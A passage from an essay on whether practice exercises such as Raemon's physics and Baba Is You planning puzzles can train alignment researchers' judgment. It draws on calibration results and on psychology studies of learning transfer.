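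The threat modeller should therefore write down beforehand how much each result would change their confidence in the claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that the experiment has a 60% chance of finding a difference if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim should move to 67% if the experiment finds a difference and to 36% if it doesn't. If those chances were 60% and 55%, that person should move only to 52% or 47%, and the experiment would hardly be worth forecasting.

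This exercise sometimes shows that a planned test is nearly irrelevant to the claim. But the 60% and the 30% are conceptual judgments about how today's models resemble future ones, and the experiment doesn't test them. As with a toy model's faithfulness, the learner gets clear feedback on everything except whether the result bears on the original worry.

### Raemon's puzzles

Practice problems avoid the wait for an experiment, because somebody already knows the answer. Raemon's training plan in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, for example, uses physics puzzles and has three nested loops. In the innermost loop, Raemon works on a puzzle until 95% confident of the answer, checks it, and reviews the thinking that led to it. Raemon's grade depends partly on the answer but mostly on having learned something new about how to think. In the middle loop, Raemon checks for improvement at the puzzles.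 In the outermost loop, Raemon checks for improvement at real work and considers which other exercises might help with it.

The innermost loop can expose overconfidence quickly. A solver who is right 95% of the time would miss three or more out of ten puzzles only about 1% of the time. The outer loops give slower and vaguer feedback, and the outermost has the same feedback problem that the exercises are meant to solve.

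Raemon considered physics puzzles inadequate and wanted to use them to find something better. In the discussion of the post, Raemon said they would give up and count the project as a failure if six months of work had not produced a much better set of exercises.

By 2024 Raemon was using an exercise based on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally experiment freely. Participants had to plan a whole level in advance, write down each step with a probability, and try to succeed on the first attempt. Raemon gave it individually to three early-career alignment researchers. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All three plans failed. They tried twice more with new assumptions, and all nine predictions were wrong.

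One of the nine forecasts was 60%. If the other eight were 70%, the average Brier score was 0.48, nearly twice the 0.25 the researchers would have got by always forecasting 50%. Small differences in forecasting skill take hundreds of trials to detect, but nine were enough to detect an error this large. If the stated probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about 1 in 38,000.

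The researchers could also see why they had made the mistake. They had said aloud that they wouldn't normally consider the assumption likely, and then rated it likely because their plan needed it. A similar mistake would be hard to catch in an alignment proposal, where there is no game to test whether an assumption is true.

More discouragingly, they learned little during the session. After receiving immediate, unambiguous feedback twice, all but one still said about 70%. Clear feedback may be necessary for learning, but here it was not enough to correct even a simple calibration error within a few attempts.

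A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, seemed to do better. One participant planned the level correctly on the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low probability of working. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance of success and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were. Raemon didn't randomly assign anyone or test people before and after training, so these sessions show how people plan but not whether the exercise improves their planning.

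In the same account, Raemon reported no result yet that "clearly helps". That September Raemon published *Skills from a Year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, which lists skills that seemed worth practising but doesn't measure anyone's improvement. The planning exercise arguably meets the six-month condition, since it resembles research planning more closely than a physics puzzle does. But that condition was about the quality of the exercises, and even good exercises are useful only if they make people better at something else.

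### Whether the practice transfers

The participant who raised Faraday as a counterexample also expected practice on trivial problems, meaning those with a known solution or a known method for finding one, to help mainly with other trivial problems. This objection is serious. Readers of a physics puzzle book know that each question has an answer, that the page contains enough information to find it, and that somebody thought the question worth asking, but a conceptual researcher can't assume any of this.

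Raemon's reply to the Darwin example applies here too, since the alternative is still to explore for years and hope for good taste. Raemon would want many people to do that anyway, but thought it would be sad if nothing better existed. The reply is a good reason to try the exercises, but it doesn't show that they work.

Raemon's own experience partly supports the objection. Within a couple of hours, Raemon became good at a calibration game, in which players rate how sure they are of their answers, but the skill didn't transfer very well to predictions about topics Raemon cared about. Another commenter tried planning ahead in *Snakebird*, a different puzzle game, and eventually beat six bonus levels that had seemed impossible a few days earlier, which shows transfer to harder problems within the same game.

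Psychologists have measured transfer more carefully. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people think of it unaided. Some students first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About 30% of them solved the medical problem without a hint, and about 75% did so when told that the story might help. Many people knew the idea but didn't notice that it applied. Raemon's habit of asking workshop participants how a puzzle connects to their jobs may therefore be a useful part of the training.

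Studies of commercial brain training are less encouraging. Simons and colleagues reviewed them in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (2016) and found extensive evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday life.

Training aimed at a particular error has done better. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students one training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Their timetables determined whether they took it before or after a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them the case was a test. Students who had already taken the training were 29%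 less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. Raemon's planning exercise also aims at a particular error, so it may be more likely to transfer than general puzzle practice. But the business case had a known best answer, as did the law school questions on which the Princeton philosophy students improved.

AI models can also reuse research experience. In experiments reported in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted which changes to an AI system would work best. Knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the best improvement found within a fixed number of selections by 15.8%. Knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%, about three quarters as much. But the settings were fairly similar, since they all involved developing or running AI models, and people may not learn in the same way.

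Raemon's post sketches a direct test on people. Participants would work through difficult problems from several very different fields, in random order, while predicting whether their current approach would turn out to be a dead end. A control group would skip the programme. If the practice transfers, people who meet a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who meet it early. If 40% of people solved a problem early and 60% solved it late, the test would need about 94 people in each group, according to the formula used for habits A and B. That is far more than attend a workshop.

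Even a positive result would only show that skill transfers from some solved problems to others. Before and after the programme, the organisers could also ask participants to forecast the results of alignment experiments that nobody has run yet. Participants could not do well on these forecasts by guessing a puzzle designer's intended solution, because there would be none.
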